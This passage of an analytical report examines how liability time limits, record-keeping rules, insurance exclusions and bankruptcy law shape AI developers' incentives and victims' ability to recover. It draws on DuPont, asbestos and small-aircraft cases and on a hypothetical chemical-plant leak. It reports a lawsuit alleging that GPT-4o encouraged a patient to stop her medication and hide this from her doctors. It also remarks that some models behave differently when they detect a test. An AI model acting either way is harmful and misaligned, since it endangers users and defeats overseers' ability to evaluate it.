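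The cut-off date therefore matters little for a short-lived chatbot but can matter a great deal for an open-weight model. If people kept using copies of the model at a steady rate, the ARCH Act's five-year cut-off would remove 61% of the expected liability at a 10% discount rate. Most users will move to a better model, though. The risk is most likely to persist when a company has built the model into equipment, or when the model has a dangerous ability that attackers cannot easily get elsewhere.

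Latent harm is the other case in which the date matters. If an illness appears twenty years after exposure, a ten-year long-stop from release removes all of the developer's liability, whatever the discount rate. The EU's 25-year limit would cover people exposed in the first five years after release, a period that accounts for 82% of a model's total use if that use halves every two years. But even an open-ended window gives the developer only a weak reason to prevent such an illness, because at a 10% discount rate a dollar due in twenty years is worth 14 cents today.

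### DuPont's calculation

Internal documents that emerged in lawsuits make it possible to apply this kind of arithmetic to the chemical company DuPont, which for six decades emitted PFOA (also known as C8), a toxic compound it used to make Teflon. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, use the case to explain how lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation can all fail at once. They calculated whether polluting was worthwhile for shareholders. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), a summary of an earlier version, managers who could foresee every later legal bill would still have chosen to pollute if they put the chance of getting caught below 19%.

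That earlier version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* identifies the long delay between emitting the chemical and paying for it as the key factor. The decision it analyses dates from 1984. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company DuPont had spun off, agreed to settle about 3,550 injury suits for $671 million. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar due in 33 years is worth about four cents now.

DuPont's long liability window did not stop the pollution, even though victims could still sue many years later. A ten-year limit would have made matters worse, because managers would have had no damages to fear even if they were certain that someone would find out.

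Rules that require incident reports and logs may make a developer more careful than a longer window would, at least when most disasters would otherwise go untraced. With a constant risk and a 10% discount rate, abolishing a ten-year long-stop raises a developer's expected liability by 58%, while doubling the chance that investigators trace a disaster to the developer's model raises it by 100%.

Managers can also misjudge the chance of getting caught. The 2017 summary called DuPont's bet reasonable partly because 3M, another user of the chemical, had avoided such heavy liability. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over PFOA and related chemicals.

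### Small aircraft after eighteen years

The 1994 law that ends most claims against makers of small aircraft after eighteen years created something close to an experiment. About two thirds of the fleet had already passed that age, so the law affected most planes at once. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the cut-off to study moral hazard, people's tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for an accident.

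In a working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) sampled 20,000 planes from a registry of more than 210,000 and followed them from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they oversampled planes that had crashed, then weighted the results to match the whole fleet. They compared planes over and under eighteen years old, before and after the 1994 law, and adjusted for age, model, year of manufacture and type of use. If planes became safer at eighteen for some reason other than the law, the same pattern should have appeared before 1994.

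The law cut the yearly chance of an accident for planes past the limit by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. A separate test using only the years after 1994 and models whose planes were then reaching eighteen years old gave almost the same result. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no effect. They also compared seventeen-year-old planes with nineteen-year-old ones and found a drop of about 15%, though it was not statistically significant. The estimate in the published article is 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

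The researchers attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer sue. Owners retired old planes sooner, and the share of planes in active use fell by about 5%. Pilots flew much less at night, when flying is more dangerous. To measure other precautions, the researchers looked at crashes that investigators had blamed entirely on bad weather, since these should happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In those crashes, the law made it 14.5% more likely that the plane had passed an inspection within the past year. Crews were also more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan.

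The evidence is weaker for serious accidents. In the working paper, only minor accidents fell, and its authors thought the estimated drop of nearly 100% was too large. They also estimated that the law would save 58 lives a year, but that assumes fatal crashes fell as much as other accidents. Tabarrok's summary of the published article, however, reports that both minor and major accidents declined when mechanical failure was not involved.

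Helland and Tabarrok designed their study to isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. They could do this because any plane that turned eighteen in 1994 had left the factory by 1976, when its maker had no final date for liability to rely on. The study therefore cannot show whether manufacturers became less careful. Nor can it answer the more important question for AI, which is whether a developer designs a model less carefully when it knows that its liability will end.

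### Why bystanders are different

Helland and Tabarrok's theory helps show how far their result applies to AI. A manufacturer that bears a share s of the loss from an accident spends on safety until its last dollar prevents only 1/s dollars of expected harm. The user, who bears the rest, stops at 1/(1 − s) dollars. If they split the loss equally, each stops when the last dollar prevents $2 of harm, although society would gain from more spending. No split gives both a full incentive. The manufacturer can do little more to make an old plane safer, so it makes sense for the pilot to bear the loss.

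A family living near the chemical plant did not choose the AI agent that controls the valves and may not know that it exists. They cannot reduce their risk as a pilot can, by flying less at night or asking for an inspection. If a long-stop leaves them to bear the loss, it gives the developer less reason to be careful without giving anyone else more reason. This supports the 1994 law's exemption for people outside the aircraft.

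The company that runs the plant is more like a pilot, because it can install gas detectors, limit what the agent is allowed to do, or replace an old model. The aviation study gives some support for a long-stop on that company's own claims against the developer, provided the townspeople can still sue the company. But Helland and Tabarrok warn that aviation is heavily regulated and gives users plenty of safety information, so users of other products might not respond the same way.

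### Other evidence on liability and safety

Liability can also make people less safe by keeping old products in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that small-aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, cutting sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole drop.

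Something similar could happen if fear of old claims made new AI control systems expensive and factories kept their old ones. This is less likely with a model that the developer runs online, because the developer can withdraw the old version.

In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, the broadest study of American limits on liability, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) compared accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths, across states that adopted different limits between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that the limits together led to about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper and easier to get. The consumer group Public Citizen called an earlier version, which estimated 14,222 fewer deaths, "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths Relies* (2005).

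Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about long-stops, because most of the laws in the study limited the size of awards or changed rules of evidence. The explanation also depends on products that prevent accidents. It could apply to an AI system that diagnoses cancer, since a patient may be worse off without it, but it applies much less well to a model that helps someone design a weapon. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find novel products harder to judge than familiar ones, so liability may discourage innovations that would have been safer.

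Shepherd's later study, *Products Liability and Economic Activity* (2013), examined long-stops themselves. Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, quotes its finding that long-stops raised the number of businesses, employment and production in the industries concerned. The study measured economic activity, not accidents.

Pollution provides some evidence that liability makes companies more careful. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states whose hazardous waste cleanup laws imposed strict liability with states whose laws did not. It finds that strict liability made toxic spills less frequent and less severe, but only after accounting for the possibility that spills had influenced which states adopted the laws. Small firms, which have less to lose, may have specialised in the riskier processes.

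None of this research shows whether a long-stop leads manufacturers to design less safe products. Comparing states with different laws may not settle the question, because manufacturers usually design one product for the whole country. Indiana's ten-year long-stop would hardly change the design of a car or an AI model that its maker also sells in California, which has no general long-stop. A federal or EU-wide rule might influence developers more.

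### Damages larger than the company

A company can lose no more than it owns, however long the window stays open. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that is worth $5 billion, has a model that might cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the expected loss to society and to the company, which can pay at most $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the company |
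|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. But under strict liability, a company that considers only its own finances will choose the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in total, including the expected loss. The advanced programme would cost it $75 million and the comprehensive one $205 million.

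Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, it would cost the company $50 million, less than the basic one. But if they required the comprehensive programme, the company would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage both of the stronger programmes, but on these figures it would encourage only the advanced one.

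A long-stop can undo even that gain. Suppose it removes 37% of the company's expected loss, as a ten-year limit does when the risk is constant and the discount rate is 10%. The basic programme then costs the company $42 million in total, so it no longer has a reason to pay $50 million for the advanced one. Under strict liability, where the claim doesn't depend on carelessness, the long-stop changes nothing in this example because the company would choose the basic programme either way.

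Large and distant liabilities also give companies a reason to shift the claims onto someone else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that the delay between exposure and disease gives companies many ways to avoid paying. They focus on one method, moving dangerous work into separate firms with few assets. In a later book chapter, they link changes in American liability rules from the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky industries.

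An AI developer could try to avoid liability by having a small company modify and release its riskiest models. The ARCH Act would make this harder by extending liability to the maker of the base model, but a longer liability window would give developers more reason to try.

Financially weak companies sometimes respond to distant liability by growing instead of taking more care. *Growing Out of Trouble?* examines firms whose workers had been exposed to chemicals that scientists had newly identified as causes of cancer. These firms, especially the financially weak ones, tended to buy large businesses in unrelated industries. Their managers were plainly reacting to the liability, but buying another business does not make the original work safer.

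Danzon saw the bankruptcies of three large companies facing asbestos claims as a sign that liability had failed to deter them, either because they could not have foreseen the disease or the lawsuits, or because bankruptcy was cheaper than prevention. A longer window would deter a company only if its managers could foresee the claims and expected the company to survive them.

Courts may also reduce the damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. A developer could reasonably expect to pay less than the full cost of a disaster even if it had the money.

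### What managers see

The people who approve a model's release in 2027 may have left the company long before a lawsuit in 2045. They will already have received their bonuses, and later shareholders will bear the cost of the lawsuit. Managers who own shares would lose money in 2027 if investors understood the risk and the share price fell, but investors cannot price in a flaw that only the safety team knows about.

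DuPont's case suggests that short-sighted managers are only part of the problem. Shapira and Zingales found that polluting made sense even for a manager who cared only about shareholders' long-term returns, so making managers keep their shares longer would not have changed that calculation.

An English prosecutor could charge a retired executive with manslaughter decades after a release, because the offence has no time limit. The company's bankruptcy or a spin-off would not protect the executive from prison. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the executive was personally grossly negligent, which is difficult when dozens of people share responsibility for a release.

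A longer window can also discourage managers from learning about risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's own tests can help claimants show that its model caused the harm and that managers knew of the danger. A longer window gives claimants more time to sue and use a worrying test result against the company. A company can use careful testing as evidence of reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan still expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers.

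If a model runs on the developer's servers, logs may show that an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan calls this a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. A longer liability window would give investigators more time but would not supply the missing logs.

### Making smaller cases pay for the larger risk

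Some disasters would leave no court to award damages, so no time limit could affect a developer's incentive to prevent them. Gabriel Weil, the Touro law professor who criticised Illinois SB 3444, has proposed that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of a much larger disaster. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money and courts still functioned. Weil would drop the proof of malice or recklessness that American courts normally require for punitive damages.

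Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and the developer is worth $20 billion. The developer could not pay the other $480 billion, so each year the flaw creates $480 million of expected harm that ordinary damages cannot cover. If the flaw also causes two small accidents a year, a court could add $240 million to the damages in each. The developer would then face the full expected cost of the flaw and have a reason to fix it.

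Time limits would matter much less under this plan. The small accidents would probably begin soon after release, so families could sue within even a short long-stop, and the developer would have to pay early enough that discounting would make little difference. Courts would still need to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and two experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

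American constitutional law is another obstacle. If each small accident caused $10 million in harm, the punitive damages in this example would be 24 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. Courts in much of Europe do not award punitive damages.

Some dangers would also produce no small accidents to sue over. A model that helps a terrorist make a lethal virus may do no visible harm until the virus spreads. And if a small case could lead to a very large award, a developer would have even more reason not to investigate what else the same flaw might do. To address that problem, Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers look for these risks and deal with them.

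## Can old claims still be proved and paid?

A family that sues in time must still prove its case and then find someone who can pay. In the chemical-plant example, investigators do not trace the 2031 leak to a 2027 model until 2038. The families would then want the model's weights, a record of the version and settings the plant used, and logs of what the agent read from the sensors and did to the valves. To prove carelessness, they would also want the developer's training and test records and testimony from the people who approved the release.

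### What developers must keep

Under the EU's AI Act, documents that describe a high-risk system must be kept much longer than records of what the system did. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out both duties. The system's provider must keep its technical documentation and quality-management records for ten years after the system goes on the market. The technical documentation includes test reports signed by the responsible staff, so a family's lawyer could also use it to find out whom to question. But providers, and the companies that use their systems, must keep the automatic logs only for a period suited to the system's purpose, which can be as short as six months. The act does not require anyone to keep the model itself.

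Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can sign the European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign promise to keep old versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model's release. The promise does not cover most open-source models.

This ten-year period ends at about the same time as the EU's ordinary long-stop. A person with a latent injury can have 25 years to sue, but for the last fifteen the developer may lawfully have no documents left. The logs may be gone after six months.

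Victims also have no direct right to these records, because providers keep them for the authorities. Under the new product liability directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A developer that lawfully deleted its logs after six months cannot disclose them, so this presumption probably would not apply. The families could still ask the court to presume a defect if they show that one is likely but that the technology is too complex for them to prove it.

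Some dangerous systems may escape the logging duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, explains that an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Systems that only improve performance or automate work do not qualify. A developer that sells an agent to cut a water plant's energy bill could therefore argue that its product is not high-risk, though the plant's customers could reply that a failure would endanger them. The same law postponed the high-risk duties. The act generally exempts systems already on the market when those duties begin, so a control system sold in January 2027 would be exempt unless its design later changed significantly.

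American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53*, 2025) lets developers black out sensitive passages in the safety documents they publish. They must keep the blacked-out information for five years, but the law does not require them to keep weights or logs.

New York nearly went further. An earlier text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to keep test results for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterwards. Results for a model in use from 2027 to 2047 would have had to be kept until 2052. According to the National Law Review, the records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's, and the amended act takes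 effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of it, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), mentions only the five-year rule for blacked-out information.

Published documents may help fill the gap, because they show what a careful developer would have done. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge carelessness against reasonable practice, even where the whole industry does less. In 1932, for example, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. A claimant in 2045 could easily find the safety standards of 2027, but would still need evidence of what the developer did.

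### Chat logs and litigation holds

In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records, which lawyers call a litigation hold. This works well when a family's lawyer writes to the developer a month after a death, but it doesn't protect records deleted before anyone suspects the model, which might take seven years. The penalty for losing records is also limited. In a federal case, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to keep them from the other side.

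A legal hold can preserve many records but still leave gaps. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this included chats users had deleted, which it normally removes within 30 days. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large organisations. It also did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the two sides later agreed to end the duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September 2025, and OpenAI kept the logs it had already set aside.

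Families in chatbot cases sometimes have a lot of evidence. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its GPT-4o model had encouraged her to stop and to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI has not yet answered the allegations in court. Reporters reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). If she had deleted her chats, most of this record might have disappeared within a month.

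The parents can read what the model wrote, but testing the model is harder. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after Wan died, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The parents' experts would need access to a stored copy of the model to find out how often it gave other patients similar advice.

Retention rules cannot preserve testimony. Engineers change jobs, and by 2045 some of those who worked on a 2027 model will have died. If a person expects to sue but cannot yet do so, federal courts sometimes let them question a witness under oath. The person must already know that a claim is likely, which rules out most victims of latent harm.

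| Evidence | Rule or practice | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No duty under the EU's AI Act or the California and New York laws | Developer's choice |
| Version of the system | EU documentation duty for high-risk systems | 10 years from the system's launch |
| Settings, inputs and actions on a given day | EU logging duty for high-risk systems | At least 6 months |
| Chats that a user has deleted | OpenAI's normal practice | Up to 30 days |
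| Training information | EU code for general-purpose models | 10 years from release, for developers that signed |
| Test records | EU documentation duty for high-risk systems | 10 years from the system's launch |
| Safety information blacked out of published documents | California and New York laws | 5 years |
| Staff testimony | None | As long as witnesses live and remember |

A user's deleted chats may be gone within 30 days, but negligence claims over a death in the Netherlands or England have no final deadline. Such claims could still be brought after the six years of record-keeping in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill had ended.

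### Running the model again

A stored model will respond in 2045 as it would have in 2027, while witnesses forget. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. That promise is voluntary and could lapse if the company fails, which is when victims may need the evidence most.

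Open-weight models are likely to survive even if no one promises to preserve them, because thousands of people hold copies. But victims may be unable to show which model an attacker used.

A rerun will rarely reproduce the fatal output word for word. Most systems choose their words partly at random. Answers can vary even with the randomness turned off, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic. In September 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched.

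Experts can instead measure how often the model makes the mistake. Suppose either the agent or a tired operator must have opened the valve, and the two explanations seem equally likely at first. Experts feed that night's sensor readings into a stored copy of the model 10,000 times, and it opens the valve in 40 runs, or 0.4%. According to records from similar plants, operators make the same mistake 0.1% of the time in such conditions. The agent is therefore four times as likely as the operator to be responsible, which gives a probability of 80%. That would satisfy an American civil court, where the claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not.

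The calculation depends on the sensor readings in the logs. Without them, the experts would have to guess the inputs, and the developer's experts would guess differently. The experts would also need the instructions the plant gave the agent, the other software it could call, any filters the developer had placed around it, and the sampling settings. Outside services are particularly hard to rebuild, so if the agent used a weather feed or another company's model that night, the experts would need a recording of the reply. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a replay that looks artificial may not reproduce the fault.

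Digital evidence can therefore last better than memory, but only if someone decides to keep it before anyone knows it matters. With the model's weights, the logs and a description of the surrounding software, a court in 2045 could learn more about the leak than a court in 1985 could have learned about a chemical accident in 1967. The families may be worse off than asbestos victims if none of this evidence survives, because asbestos victims' workmates could at least remember which brand of insulation they had handled.

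Paper evidence has also survived by accident. In 1977 lawyers for asbestos victims obtained letters from the 1930s in which executives had discussed keeping the dangers of asbestos out of print. The letters survived because one company had stored them. A developer that automatically erases its staff's messages after 90 days would leave no similar record.

Lawmakers could require companies to keep records longer for AI systems that can kill people. Kierans and colleagues cite aviation, where standards require documentation throughout the life of safety-critical software, and argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. The EU requires pharmaceutical companies to keep the main records of a clinical trial for at least 25 years. If an AI model wrongly predicted a drug's toxicity at the laboratory stage, the trial records might survive until 2060, but the log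 of the model's error might last only months.

### When privacy law requires deletion

Keeping everything would break other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased. Its exception for data needed to bring or defend legal claims would normally cover the logs of a known accident, but is unlikely to cover every user's conversations for 25 years because one of them might sue. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only where data protection law does not provide otherwise.

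Companies often use limitation periods to justify how long they keep customers' records. A developer that could face claims for thirty years would therefore have a better argument for storing people's conversations that long. Many users would dislike that, and hackers could steal the stored conversations.

Lawmakers could set different rules for different kinds of records. A log of valve positions contains almost no personal data, so requiring industrial systems to keep such logs for 25 years would do little harm to privacy. For chatbots, lawmakers might allow deletion on request but let a relative ask for a copy soon after a user dies. The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, though some national laws do.

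Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had built with users' photos. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that they could order the erasure of a model trained unlawfully. Such an order would remove the most useful evidence in a later injury case, unless the regulator first gave a court a sealed copy.

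### Insurance for injuries that appear late

Even a family that can prove its case usually depends on the defendant's insurance to be paid. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, however late the victim sues. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, often only if the injury or mistake happened after a date set in the contract.

In the chemical-plant example, an occurrence policy for 2031 would pay for the deaths even if the families sued in 2038. Under claims-made cover, the developer would need a policy in force in 2038, and that year's insurer could have excluded old models. If the developer had closed in 2034, it would probably have no policy in 2038. Companies that close can buy an extension for late claims, but insurers usually limit it to a few years.

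Insurers call this long-tail risk, because claims keep arriving long after the insurer has collected the premium. Small errors in predicting costs grow over such periods. If an insurer expects awards to rise by 3% a year and they rise by 6%, a claim paid after twenty years will cost 78% more than planned. Courts may also change the law, and the insurer cannot go back and charge more.

AI also adds the risk that many claims will share one cause. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, note that if only a few companies develop the leading models, one model's failure could affect many applications at once. An insurer that covers ten thousand drivers can count on most of them not crashing in the same week, but ten thousand businesses that ran the same model could all make claims at once.

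### What happened with asbestos

Asbestos shows what can happen when occurrence policies cover a disease that develops slowly. Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969, fell ill and sued several manufacturers. He died before the trial. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his family's favour, and many similar suits followed. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 Americans had made claims against at least 8,400 companies by the end of 2002. By then companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion, and claimants had kept about 42 cents of each dollar after lawyers' fees and other costs.

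Asbestos claims have continued for decades after exposure. American use of asbestos peaked in 1973, but mesothelioma still killed 2,597 Americans in 2015. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that every occurrence policy in force between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of the disease could apply. Old policies that insurers had almost forgotten became valuable. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, much of it on American asbestos and pollution claims. It moved its old liabilities into a separate company.

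Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while it was still solvent, because it expected far more claims than it could pay. Its reorganisation created a trust to pay victims. The trust opened in 1988 and ran short of cash within two years. Planners had expected at most about 100,000 claims, but more than 700,000 eventually arrived. From 1995 the trust paid 10% of the value it assigned to each claim, and in 2001 it cut that to 5%. A person with mesothelioma then received $17,500 for a claim the trust valued at $350,000.

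In 1994 Congress wrote rules for such trusts into bankruptcy law. A court must appoint someone to represent people who have not yet fallen ill, and the trust must be able to treat present and future victims in much the same way. The US Government Accountability Office counted 60 trusts in 2011, with assets of about $37 billion. They had paid $17.5 billion on about 3.3 million claims since 1988, an average of roughly $5,300 each. The median trust paid 25% of a claim's assigned value. Many of those claims were for mild conditions, and sick people could often collect from several trusts and sue companies that were still solvent.

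Late proof caused trouble for defendants too. In 2014 Garlock, a gasket maker, persuaded a bankruptcy judge that its past settlements were a poor guide to what it owed. The judge had let Garlock examine fifteen old cases and found that in every one, claimants or their lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products. He put Garlock's liability at $125 million, while the claimants had asked for at least $1 billion. A register of which sites used which AI models would make it harder to withhold that kind of evidence.

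An AI developer's bankruptcy could leave victims with less than asbestos victims received. Johns-Manville's trust could draw on a reorganised company that still sold building materials. An AI developer's main assets are its staff, who may leave after a disaster, and its latest models, which may be out of date within a year or two. Victims would also have fewer defendants to claim against than the 8,400 in the asbestos litigation. The 1994 rules apply only to asbestos, so a court would have to use its more general powers to set up a similar trust.

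After Piper Aircraft, a maker of small planes, went bankrupt in 1991, a representative sought money for people who would die in future crashes of planes already in service. A federal appeals court refused in 1995, because those people had no contact with Piper or its planes before the bankruptcy and nobody could identify them. By the same reasoning, if the model's developer goes bankrupt in 2029, the families of townspeople who die in 2031 would get nothing from the bankruptcy. They could still sue, but the company might no longer exist.

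### How insurers have responded to AI

Insurers added broad exclusions for pollution and asbestos in the 1980s, after the claims had begun to arrive. With AI they have moved sooner. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced its generative AI exclusions in January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

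- One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability policy.
- A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products after sale.

For deaths, the broad exclusion could remove cover for the plant's operator, and the products exclusion could remove it for a developer that sells its software. Both sides would argue about whether an agent that controls valves is "generative" AI. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from Big I, a trade association of independent insurance agents, reports a related complaint that the definitions in insurers' filings do not separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys. A factory could therefore lose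 cover because of a supplier's chatbot.

In 2025 Berkley, an American insurer, introduced a wider "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the managers of employee benefit plans. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI, and over a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. In January 2026 Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) advised insurers to consider AI-specific terms because states were creating many new rights to sue.

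State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard policies, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026). But in July 2026 a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. A lawyer quoted in the same article expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would cover AI for a higher premium instead.

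Until an insurer adds an exclusion, an ordinary policy may cover AI injuries because it does not mention them, which insurers call silent cover. If it is an occurrence policy, it covers injuries from the year it was in force even if the claim comes decades later, just as policies from the 1950s paid for asbestos injuries. A person injured by an AI system in 2025 might be able to claim under a 2025 policy in 2045, so the policy document is worth keeping. A 2027 policy might exclude the same injury.

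The exclusions may also reflect insurers' experience with PFAS, the chemicals behind the DuPont and 3M settlements. Big I counted 554 filings to exclude PFAS from coverage in the first few months of 2026, decades after the pollution began.

Large developers can arrange special insurance, but the amounts are small compared with the cost of a disaster. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. At $10 million per death, that would pay claims for at most 30 deaths.

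### When the developer has closed or changed hands

A developer that closes can put its money out of reach long before the time limit expires. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, generally allows suits against a dissolved company for three years. A company that closes under a court's supervision must also set money aside for unknown claims that are likely to arise within five years, or up to ten if the court extends the period. It bases that amount only on facts it knows, so it would set aside nothing for a flaw that nobody had found. In England, a court can restore a dissolved company to the register at any time so that someone can sue it for a personal injury. The company will have no money, but a successful claimant can pursue its old insurer.

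Companies can also sell their business and leave the debts behind. In most American states, a firm that buys another's assets does not take on its liabilities unless it agrees to, the sale is really a merger, the buyer is a continuation of the old company, or the sale was meant to cheat creditors. California also holds some other buyers liable. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder after the manufacturer had sold its business and dissolved. The state's Supreme Court let him sue the buyer, which was still making the same ladders under the same name. A few other states follow this rule, but Texas does not. In California, a buyer that kept selling a developer's 2027 model could be liable, while one that took only the engineers and computers probably would not be.

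Some AI companies have made deals that don't fit these categories. In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character Technologies and licensed its technology without buying the company. Megan Garcia sued both companies over her son's death, and in 2025 the judge allowed claims against Google to go ahead, partly because she alleged that it had helped build the product. A victim would have a harder case against a buyer that had played no part in building the product.

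A financially healthy company may try to move its liabilities into a weaker one. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law to split a subsidiary and move its liabilities from claims that its talcum powder caused cancer into a new company, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court threw out the filing in 2023 because the new company was not in financial distress, and two later attempts also failed. An AI developer in real financial distress might have a better chance of using bankruptcy this way.

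### Requiring money in advance

Lawmakers can reduce these problems by making developers show, before they release a model, that they can pay claims, as nuclear law does for reactor operators. Weil and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, like the insurance drivers must buy. They note that a terrorist who used an AI system would rarely have assets a court could seize, which is a reason to seek payment from developers.

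The type of insurance would matter as much as the amount. A developer could meet a simple insurance requirement with a claims-made policy, renew it each year, and let it lapse on the day the company closed. The law would need to specify occurrence cover, or a fund that outlasts the company. American hazardous waste rules, for example, require the owner of a landfill to guarantee money for thirty years of care after the site closes.

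An industry can also pay victims collectively when a defendant has disappeared. Since 2014, British insurers have funded a scheme for people with mesothelioma who cannot trace their employer or its insurer. The EU's product liability directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without public money.

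The same financial security could also pay to preserve evidence. The AI Act leaves each member state to decide how a bankrupt provider's documents stay available for the rest of the ten years, but it has no similar rule for the model's weights. When releasing a model, a developer could deposit a copy with an independent custodian, along with the software needed to run it and a fee for storage. The archive would need to be closely guarded, because it would include some models that terrorists would want to steal.

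## Can a time limit be changed after the disaster?

A legislature that has set too short a time limit can try to extend it after people have died. The original limit matters less if courts allow this, because otherwise the legislature has to set a long enough limit before anyone knows what kind of disaster to plan for. Courts mostly consider whether the limit had already expired when the legislature acted, and whether the case is civil or criminal.

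### Extending, reviving and creating claims

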